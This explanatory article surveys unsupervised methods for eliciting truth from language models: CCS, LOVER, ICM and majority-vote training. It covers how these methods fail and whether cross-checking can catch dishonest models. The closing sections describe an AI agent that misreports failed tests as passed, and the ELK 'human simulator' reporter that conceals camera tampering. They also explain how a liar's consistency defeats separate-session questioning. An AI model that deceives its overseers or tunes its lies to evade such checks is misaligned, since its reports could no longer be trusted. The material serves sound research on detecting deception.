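Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

They also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were barely affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may not show that the probe can find the truth behind a false output, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models. The drop may have come from the odd prompt and not from imitation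 of falsehoods.

Another result raised doubts about how much the logical rule contributed. For each question, the team subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state, then found the *direction* (a weighted sum of the numbers) along which these differences varied most. Splitting the questions along that direction was right 70.1% of the time. This method, a form of *principal component analysis* (PCA), does not use the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

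### Why almost any feature satisfies the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule doesn't single out truth. (Sebastian Farquhar also worked on semantic entropy.) Take any yes/no feature of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

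(h + 1 − h − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer to each question is simply h.

The table shows this for a probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks whether a question starts with "Are".

| Question | Right answer | p⁺ and p⁻, truth probe | p⁺ and p⁻, "Are" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Are trout mammals? | no | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
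| Is Paris in France? | yes | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Is Paris in Japan? | no | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, but the second is right only half the time. The rule checks only that a probe accepts exactly one of the two answers to each question, not which one.

Normalisation doesn't solve this, because it removes information about which word ends the text but not about how that word combines with the question. The "Are" probe depends on that combination, since it accepts "Yes" after "Are" and "No" after "Is". The truth probe also depends on a combination of the last word and the question, so a normalisation that removed all such combinations would also remove the information about truth.

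A second theorem extends the argument to probes that give intermediate probabilities. If a probe gives 0.95 and 0.04, replacing these with 0.05 and 0.96 reverses the answer. The sum is still 0.01 away from 1, so the first term of the loss doesn't change. The second term changes slightly, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version of the loss that treats values near 0 and near 1 alike. With that version, one can reverse a probe's answers to any chosen set of questions without changing its loss.

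The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state can express them.

### Probes that found a random word or a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in several models, including Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. CCS had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the trained probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly. PCA also separated the prompts by these words.

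Real datasets are unlikely to contain such an odd feature, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated after each review that she thought it was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

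The opinion was less explicit in a third experiment, which asked for the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and right answers about everything else. The prompt didn't state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA mostly gave the right answers here.

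These experiments show that a probe can predict a character's opinion, but the probe may not be reading a representation of the character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film review experiment, the probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

### Whether truth stands out

A defender of CCS can accept the theorems and still argue that the feature training finds is often truth. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on Amazon product reviews, and it averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. A probe that had learned a quirk of the Amazon reviews would be unlikely to transfer to questions about physical common sense.

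Farquhar and colleagues agree that the most prominent feature may be the model's knowledge but see no reason to expect this in general. They tested CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid myths made the probe more accurate. If the probe were detecting the model's knowledge, this instruction should have made no difference.

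Other evidence suggests that models represent the truth even when their outputs are false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers still usually recovered the right answer. But the best of these probes learned from labels, so the result is stronger evidence that a truth feature exists than that a consistency rule can find it.

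Collin Burns argued in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, that methods without labels scale better than methods that need them, and may be able to recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. Burns also expected only a few features to look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could look like knowledge when researchers probe the model.

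### Which features richer rules rule out

Negation is a weak rule, so a natural response is to add more. The First Lady question shows what this can achieve. Suppose a probe judges four claims:

1. Franklin Roosevelt was President when World War 2 ended.
2. Eleanor Roosevelt was Franklin Roosevelt's wife.
3. Claims 1 and 2 are both true.
4. Eleanor Roosevelt was First Lady when World War 2 ended.

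The conjunction rule requires the probe to accept claim 3 exactly when it accepts both claims 1 and 2. The sub-question rule, which applies compositional consistency to the probe, requires the same verdict on claims 3 and 4, because the First Lady here is the President's wife and Eleanor Roosevelt married no other President. A probe that accepts claims 1 and 2 must therefore also accept claim 4.

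All the features in the table obey the negation rule, as long as the probe gives the opposite verdict on each claim's negation.

| What the probe tracks | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | false | true | false | false | none |
| The truth with every verdict reversed | true | false | true | true | conjunction |
| Whether the claim contains "wife" | false | true | false | false | none |
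| Whether the claim contains "Eleanor" | false | true | false | true | sub-question |
| The beliefs of someone who thinks Roosevelt lived until 1946 | true | true | true | true | none |

The extra rules remove two of the false solutions: the reversed probe, which negation alone can't distinguish from the truth, and the probe that accepts every claim containing "Eleanor". The "wife" probe passes by chance, and a few more claims would rule it out. For example, it would reject the true claim that Harry Truman was President when the war ended, but accept the claim that he was President then and his wife was Bess.

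Checking more claims would not expose the person with the false belief about Roosevelt, who has made one factual mistake and reasoned correctly from it. Their beliefs follow every logical rule that the truth does, because logical rules don't depend on when Roosevelt died.

There are 16 ways to judge the four claims true or false, and all of them can satisfy the negation rule. The conjunction rule leaves eight, and the sub-question rule leaves four, one for each combination of verdicts on claims 1 and 2. Logic alone can't rule out any of these four. With 20 independent facts, more than a million coherent sets of beliefs remain, and only one is entirely true.

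A model doesn't represent all of these sets, and a probe can find a false but coherent set only if the model represents it prominently enough. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer rules to eliminate features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people. Such rules could still help if a model represents a character's beliefs only in fragments, since the gaps would cause contradictions, but those gaps should shrink as models get better at simulating people.

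Known answers can narrow the possibilities further, just as the program that computes remainders needed one outside fact. Labeling "Roosevelt died in April 1945" as true would rule out the person in the table. But a set of beliefs that is right about everything humans can check and wrong about something they can't would still fit both the rules and the labels.

### Probes and verifiers since 2025

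Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with the full CCS loss and with each of its two terms alone. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with the full loss had an average accuracy of 96%. Accuracy was 94% with only the second term, which rewards confidence, and 65% with only the first term, which contains the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

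A probe can satisfy the first term by giving 0.5 to every text, but that is only part of why the term failed. When Schouten and Bloem blocked the simplest ways of doing this, accuracy stayed at about 64%. They explain that hidden states barely vary along many directions, so the two probabilities stay near 0.5 and add up to roughly 1 regardless of the texts' content. The second term steers the probe towards directions with more variation, where consistency is more informative, which also explains why CCS tends to find whatever feature is most prominent.

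Schouten and Bloem also found a case of this without planting anything, in COPA, a dataset where a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the choices are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". CCS was right only 59% of the time on average. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two texts in each pair contrast. The top direction separated unpleasant choices from pleasant ones. The second picked the more plausible choice 70% of the time, so the model did represent plausibility, but less prominently than sentiment. A researcher can use the ranking to spot that a dataset contains more than one contrasting feature, but still has to work out which one is truth.

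#### Rules that compare several answers

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, extended CCS beyond yes/no questions. Their method, LOVER, generates several reasoning chains for each question and adds "This is a true answer" or "This is a false answer" to each. A small network reads the model's hidden states and learns to judge the chains under three rules:

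- A chain can't be both true and false.
- Chains with the same final answer get the same verdict.
- Exactly one of the different final answers is right.

LOVER then picks either the answer whose chains have the highest total score, which also favours common answers, or the answer with the highest-scoring single chain. The table shows the accuracy of each version with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the school maths problems. Taking the most common answer without a verifier gives 43.8% accuracy.

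| Rules used in training | Total score | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| Without negation | 51.8% | 34.8% |
| Without "same answer, same verdict" | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| Without "exactly one answer is right" | 50.0% | 38.1% |

The rules matter most when the verifier can't rely on how common an answer is. Without the third rule, the network tended to accept every answer, a false solution that satisfies negation perfectly.

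Across three models and four datasets, LOVER beat the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The gains were smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B improved only from 89.5% to 91.4%.

The third rule is false whenever all the sampled answers are wrong. If every chain gives the same wrong answer, the rule requires the network to accept it. The main experiments also didn't include a misleading opinion like Alice's. Her beliefs could satisfy all three rules, since she too would accept exactly one answer to each question.

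#### Stress tests in 2026

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection to CCS and trains whole models on mutually consistent labels instead of using probes. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 models with CCS and other probing and prompting methods that use no labels for the task itself, and found that no method worked reliably.

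In one test, the methods had to tell right from wrong solutions to maths problems. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, while extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On a dataset of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. All but one type of method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its factual correctness.

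Unbalanced data caused further problems. If every answer in the training set is right, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so subtracting each group's average also removes information about truth. As expected, CCS did much worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. But it did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect, even though the same argument applies.

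This matters for tasks such as finding malicious code, where nearly all the available examples are harmless. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method without labels scored above 0.75 AUROC at ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

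The methods also gave confident verdicts on political value judgements, which have no factual answer. When the team mixed these with maths solutions, the methods were about equally confident in both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues didn't test richer logical rules, so it is unclear whether a method like LOVER would work better when there is a misleading opinion. They could detect the probes' failures because their test sets had labels. Someone using such a probe to find out whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways humans can't spot would have no labels to check it against, and might not notice that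 the probe was tracking something else.

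## Wrong answers on which every route agrees

Comparing routes can't reveal a mistake that a model makes on all of them. How much this limits the check depends on how common such mistakes are, what causes them, and whether developers have trained the model to agree with itself.

### Errors that survive repeated sampling

The simplest shared error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time it gets the same question. Tan and colleagues looked for such errors by taking one answer from a model at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

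The study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 80 and 100. Repeated sampling could expose at most 75% of the small model's errors and 44% of the larger model's.

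A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors, but consistently give the same wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model guessed. Tan and colleagues don't establish what causes these repeated errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training.

They also tested how well several detectors find each kind of error. For each of four models and two datasets, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent. The table shows the range of AUROC over the eight combinations.

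| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

The study's design partly causes the drop for semantic entropy. The team selected the repeated errors because 16 answers agreed, and semantic entropy measures how much ten answers at the same temperature disagree. If every selected error has zero entropy, each one ties with the right answers that have zero entropy and looks more reliable than the rest of the right answers. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. For example, if 80% of right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.40. The observed values are about what this selection alone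 would produce.

The results for P(True) and the probe are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect, because both did worse on those errors even though neither method measures variation between samples.

### What a different route can expose

Tan and colleagues didn't test decomposition, so their results don't show how many repeated errors it would catch. Madhwal and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 give indirect evidence. Decomposition caught more of the model's errors than a rule requiring at least four of seven samples to agree, so it must have caught some errors that most of the samples shared. But four matching answers out of seven is a much weaker condition than 16 out of 16.

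Whether another route helps depends on the cause of the error. The first example below is real, and the other three are invented.

| Cause | Question | Direct answer | Decomposed answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on the whole question | Who is the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married to? | Clark Gable | both of Vivien Leigh's husbands | Laurence Olivier |
| False fact | How old was Bess Truman when World War 2 ended? | 70 | 70 | 60 |
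| Misreading | A car costs $50 a day. What does it cost from 3 to 10 March inclusive? | $350 | $350 | $400 |
| Common misconception | On which continent is the world's largest desert? | Africa | Africa | Antarctica |

Decomposition exposes the shortcut because the second sub-question, "Who is Vivien Leigh married to?", doesn't mention the film.

In the second example, the model has learned the wrong birth year for Bess Truman, 1875 instead of 1885, so it subtracts the same wrong year on both routes. In the third, it overlooks the word "inclusive" and counts seven days instead of eight. The sub-question "How many days are there from 3 to 10 March inclusive?" contains the same word, so the model can overlook it again. In the last, the model has learned, wrongly, that the Sahara is the largest desert. Antarctica is larger and counts as a desert because it gets so little rain and snow.

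A tester can sometimes expose a false fact by choosing a route that avoids it. For example, Bess Truman married in 1919 at the age of 34, and the war ended 26 years later. A model that gets these facts right will put her age at the end of the war at 60, which contradicts its other answer. But the tester has to guess which fact might be wrong, and the model may also get her age at the wedding wrong.

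Some apparent shared errors come from strict marking. When Bottman and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B which place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is, it answered "Coastal mountains" on both routes. The reference answer was "the Coast Range". The two phrases share no words, so the team counted the model's answer as an error the check had missed. But the Coast Range is a chain of coastal mountains, so the answer was vague rather than false.

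### Asking a second model

A model from another developer might not have learned the same false birth year. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

They used this difference to build a better detector. A second model processes the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states predicts whether the answer is right. The detector combines this prediction with that of a probe on the first model. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the probe on Qwen's hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.85, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88.

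With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the detector worked best when it used none of the first model's states. Much of the gain may therefore come from the second model's broader knowledge. The probes need labelled answers for training, but a user without labels could still compare the two models' answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give reasons to expect less from comparing different models' answers. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

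| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above the average accuracy, will choose the same option on about 74% of the questions that both get wrong. Users can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

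The 9.6% and the 60% are compatible because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and compared one answer from each. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and counted a match only if the second model repeated the same error in every sample. Multiple-choice questions also allow far fewer possible wrong answers than open questions do.

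Suppose the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions where the first model repeats an error. When it is wrong, it gives the first model's wrong answer 60% of the time, and in 40% of those cases it repeats that answer in every sample. The overlap by Tan and colleagues' measure is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6%. In a single comparison, the second model would give the same wrong answer on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of these questions and contradict the first on the other 76%.

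A second model could thus expose many errors that repeated sampling misses. But if it is weaker than the first, it will also contradict many right answers. If it acts as a judge, it will accept the errors it shares with the first model. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### The precedent of independently written programs

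Software engineers faced the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a system compares their outputs. For example, two programs control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Disconnecting is a form of selective prediction, because the aircraft can still fly and land safely using backup procedures.

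The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

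Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

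The students' programs shared errors for reasons that resemble the causes of shared errors in language models. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

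The same misunderstanding didn't always cause failures on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of the programs fail. Using different methods can therefore expose a mistake even when people share the false belief behind it.

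The experiment counted how often programs failed on the same input, not how often they gave the same wrong output. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a mistake in any of them counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same input and still disagree. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment tested only whether failures were statistically independent. The excess of joint failures rules out independence, but it doesn't show how often comparing the programs' outputs would have missed an error.

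Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that the most demanding systems require. For example, to be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion inputs, a tester would need about three billion tests without a joint failure.

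The question has become practical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. If one model writes all the versions, they are likely to share more mistakes than programs written by 27 different students.

### Training on majority votes

Training can also create shared errors. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on questions without answers, using the models' own majority votes. TTRL stands for *test-time reinforcement learning*. For each question, the method

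1. samples 64 answers,
2. treats the most common one as correct,
3. gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest, and
4. adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely, using 32 of the samples.

This produced large gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math 7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others, so the model hadn't just memorised its own votes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

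The gains are surprising because the majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose 100 samples contain 17 copies of a wrong answer that wins the vote, 3 copies of the right answer, and 80 other wrong answers. Those 80 answers correctly receive no reward, so 80% of the rewards are correct.

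This percentage doesn't show that all 17 positive rewards in the example go to a wrong answer, so training on that question makes the wrong answer more likely. The model can still improve overall if the rewards on other questions reinforce better methods. This probably requires a model that already has a good deal of knowledge about the subject. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on easy and hard MATH-500 problems, it gained 45 percentage points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest.

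Suppose that before training, a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Ten samples would all give that wrong answer only about once in 10,000 tries, so repeated sampling would almost always reveal the uncertainty. If training that rewards the most common answer raises the wrong answer's share to 99%, ten samples will all give it about 90% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows each round. It proposes verifying answers with external tools.

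Sampling more answers wouldn't break the cycle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the errors in such votes into two parts. One comes from limited sampling, and their method reduces its effects. The other comes from questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. They conclude that, in general, nobody can identify this second part without outside supervision.

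#### Collapse after longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model with a similar reward for longer. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on true answers. When it was trained on 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved. Accuracy then fell sharply as agreement among the model's answers suddenly rose.

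After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. They could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of questions with known answers.

Other models failed in similar ways. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting. Qwen2.5 3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps.

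*Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to prevent this by taking the reward from a second view of the data or from a source separate from the model in training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the method uses both agreement across related questions and a slower-changing copy of the model. This made training more stable. But the survey notes that the rewards in such methods still depend on the model's own answers, so agreement doesn't independently guarantee correctness.

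Rewarding agreement between decompositions would have the same weakness. In the First Lady example, training could remove the disagreement by correcting Llama's direct answer, or by teaching the model the false claim that Franklin Roosevelt was still President when the war ended, so that every route gave Eleanor as the answer. Both changes would earn the full reward.

### Labels that predict each other

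*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses a richer form of agreement. Its method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and looks for the labels that best fit together. It scores a set of labels as

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate mutual predictability, ICM hides each label in turn, asks the model how probable it is given all the other labelled claims, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true.

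The search starts with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step, it labels one more claim or revises an old label, fixes any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor early choice.

Mutual predictability can distinguish between sets of labels that are equally consistent logically. For example, a model might label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that the two claims in each pair get opposite labels. But a model with some concept of harmlessness can more easily predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating if honesty is labeled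 as more harmless than lying.

The team then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of CCS probes and models trained on reference labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |
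| Which blog post did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the last task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the method could draw out an ability that their labels would have taught badly. The team also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

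ICM may avoid the collapse seen with majority votes because a fixed model scores the labels before training begins, so the trained model can't raise the score by changing its own answers. But the labels can still collapse during the search. Without the logical rules, ICM almost always gave every claim about helpful replies the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. This collapse was rare on the set of misconceptions.

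The method also finds only concepts that the model already represents prominently. In one of the team's tests, the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the task revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such limits. It treats coherence as the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers, and proves that improving coherence works when that model already approximates well the process that produced the data.

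ICM's remaining mistakes are probably systematic. The team randomly corrupted a set of correct labels until it was only as accurate as ICM's labels, then compared the two sets. Models did much better with ICM's labels, which the team suspects fit the model's existing understanding more closely. If so, the wrong labels also fit that understanding, and training on them could make a false belief more consistent.

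Canavan and colleagues stress-tested a method that takes less compute than ICM and repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They didn't stress-test ICM itself, but earlier work had found the two methods' labels about equally accurate. Like the other methods tested, the relabeling method did significantly worse when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth.

### Why a training target stops being good evidence

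Agreement is evidence of correctness only if right answers agree more often than wrong ones. Training for agreement can remove this difference even when it makes the model more accurate. In this invented example, the check compares the direct answer with the decomposed one, before and after such training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers that are right | 70% | 75% |
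| Right answers on which the routes agree | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong answers on which the routes agree | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that an answer is right when the routes agree | 88% | 76% |
| Wrong answers that the check catches | 70% | 5% |

The trained model is better, but agreement no longer helps a user tell which of its answers to trust. Agreement raised the chance that an answer was right by 18 percentage points before training, but by only about one point afterwards. A developer who tracked only the agreement rate would see a large improvement.

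Bottman and colleagues recommend combining operadic consistency with other signals and advise against using it alone as a training target. A developer who does train on agreement could reserve some kinds of decomposition for testing. Those kinds might still expose errors if the training didn't carry over to them, but the developer would need questions with known answers to find out.

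## Whether disagreement reveals dishonest answers

Disagreement between routes shows that at least one answer is wrong. It might also help to catch a model that is lying about what it believes. The idea comes from the questioning of witnesses. In the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a woman named Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel asks each elder separately what kind of tree it was, and their answers differ because they had agreed on the accusation but not on this detail.

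### Questioning one model in separate sessions

A tester can question one model in separate sessions, as Daniel questioned the two elders separately, because the model can't see in one session what it answered in another. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that testers can also reset a conversation and replay it in different ways, which is impossible with a human witness.

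Suppose an AI agent runs 240 tests on a program and 12 fail, but it tells the user that they all passed. The user then opens two new sessions with access to the same test log. In one, the user asks how many tests ran, and in the other, how many passed. An honest model can answer each question separately, and its answers will be consistent because both describe the same log. To maintain the false claim, a dishonest model must give the same number in both sessions without seeing its other answer.

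Disagreement reveals a lie only if the model doesn't recognise which questions bear on it. If the user asks "How many tests passed?", the connection is obvious, and a model that is still hiding the failures can answer 240. The model is less likely to recognise the purpose of an indirect question, such as which parts of the program most need repair.

Disagreement reveals a lie only if the model also cannot work out the same false story each time. Two human liars may invent different details, but every session runs the same model. If the model picks at random from ten equally plausible false details, two sessions match 10% of the time. If it picks one of them 95% of the time, they match at least 90% of the time. The lie about the tests is easy to repeat because "all of them passed" contains almost no invented detail.

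Finally, the lie needs enough links to facts that the tester can ask about. If the model keeps each link consistent 90% of the time, independently of the others, checking one link exposes 10% of lies and checking ten exposes 65%. A false statement about the model's own reasons for a choice may have no such links. People often surround a lie with true details, and *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) describes these embedded lies as harder to identify than deception in general.

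### False answers that fit together

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that consistency can reveal dishonesty in very capable systems. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what the predictor knows. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand well enough to know the right answers.

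At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect.

| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
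| Did anyone tamper with the camera? | yes | no |
| Does the camera show the real room? | no | yes |
| Did anyone take the diamond? | yes | no |
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | no | yes |

Each column is consistent, so splitting the last question into the other three reveals no disagreement. Asking the questions in separate sessions doesn't help either, because the human simulator starts from the same video each time and reaches the same false beliefs without any memory of its earlier answers.

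A tester could look for a subtler kind of inconsistency by comparing answers across many situations. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief tries to steal the diamond, and the AI responds with an action that looks harmless. The action gives the AI a 49% chance of tampering with the camera to hide a theft, but people think the chance is 1%. The AI also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe concludes that the AI either stopped the thief or tampered with the camera, considers the two equally likely, and has little reason to believe both happened.

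Across these situations, the human simulator therefore assigns a probability of about 25% to tampering and about 25% to a real rescue, but less than 1% to both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator assigns 49% to tampering, 1% to a rescue and 0.5% to both, which is what independence implies. The strange pattern in the human simulator's answers could reveal that it is not the direct translator.

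But training the reporter to pass such checks may teach it to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that for any set of checks, some false way of answering would pass, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, describes a bad reporter that picks one possible world fitting the camera footage and answers questions about that world.

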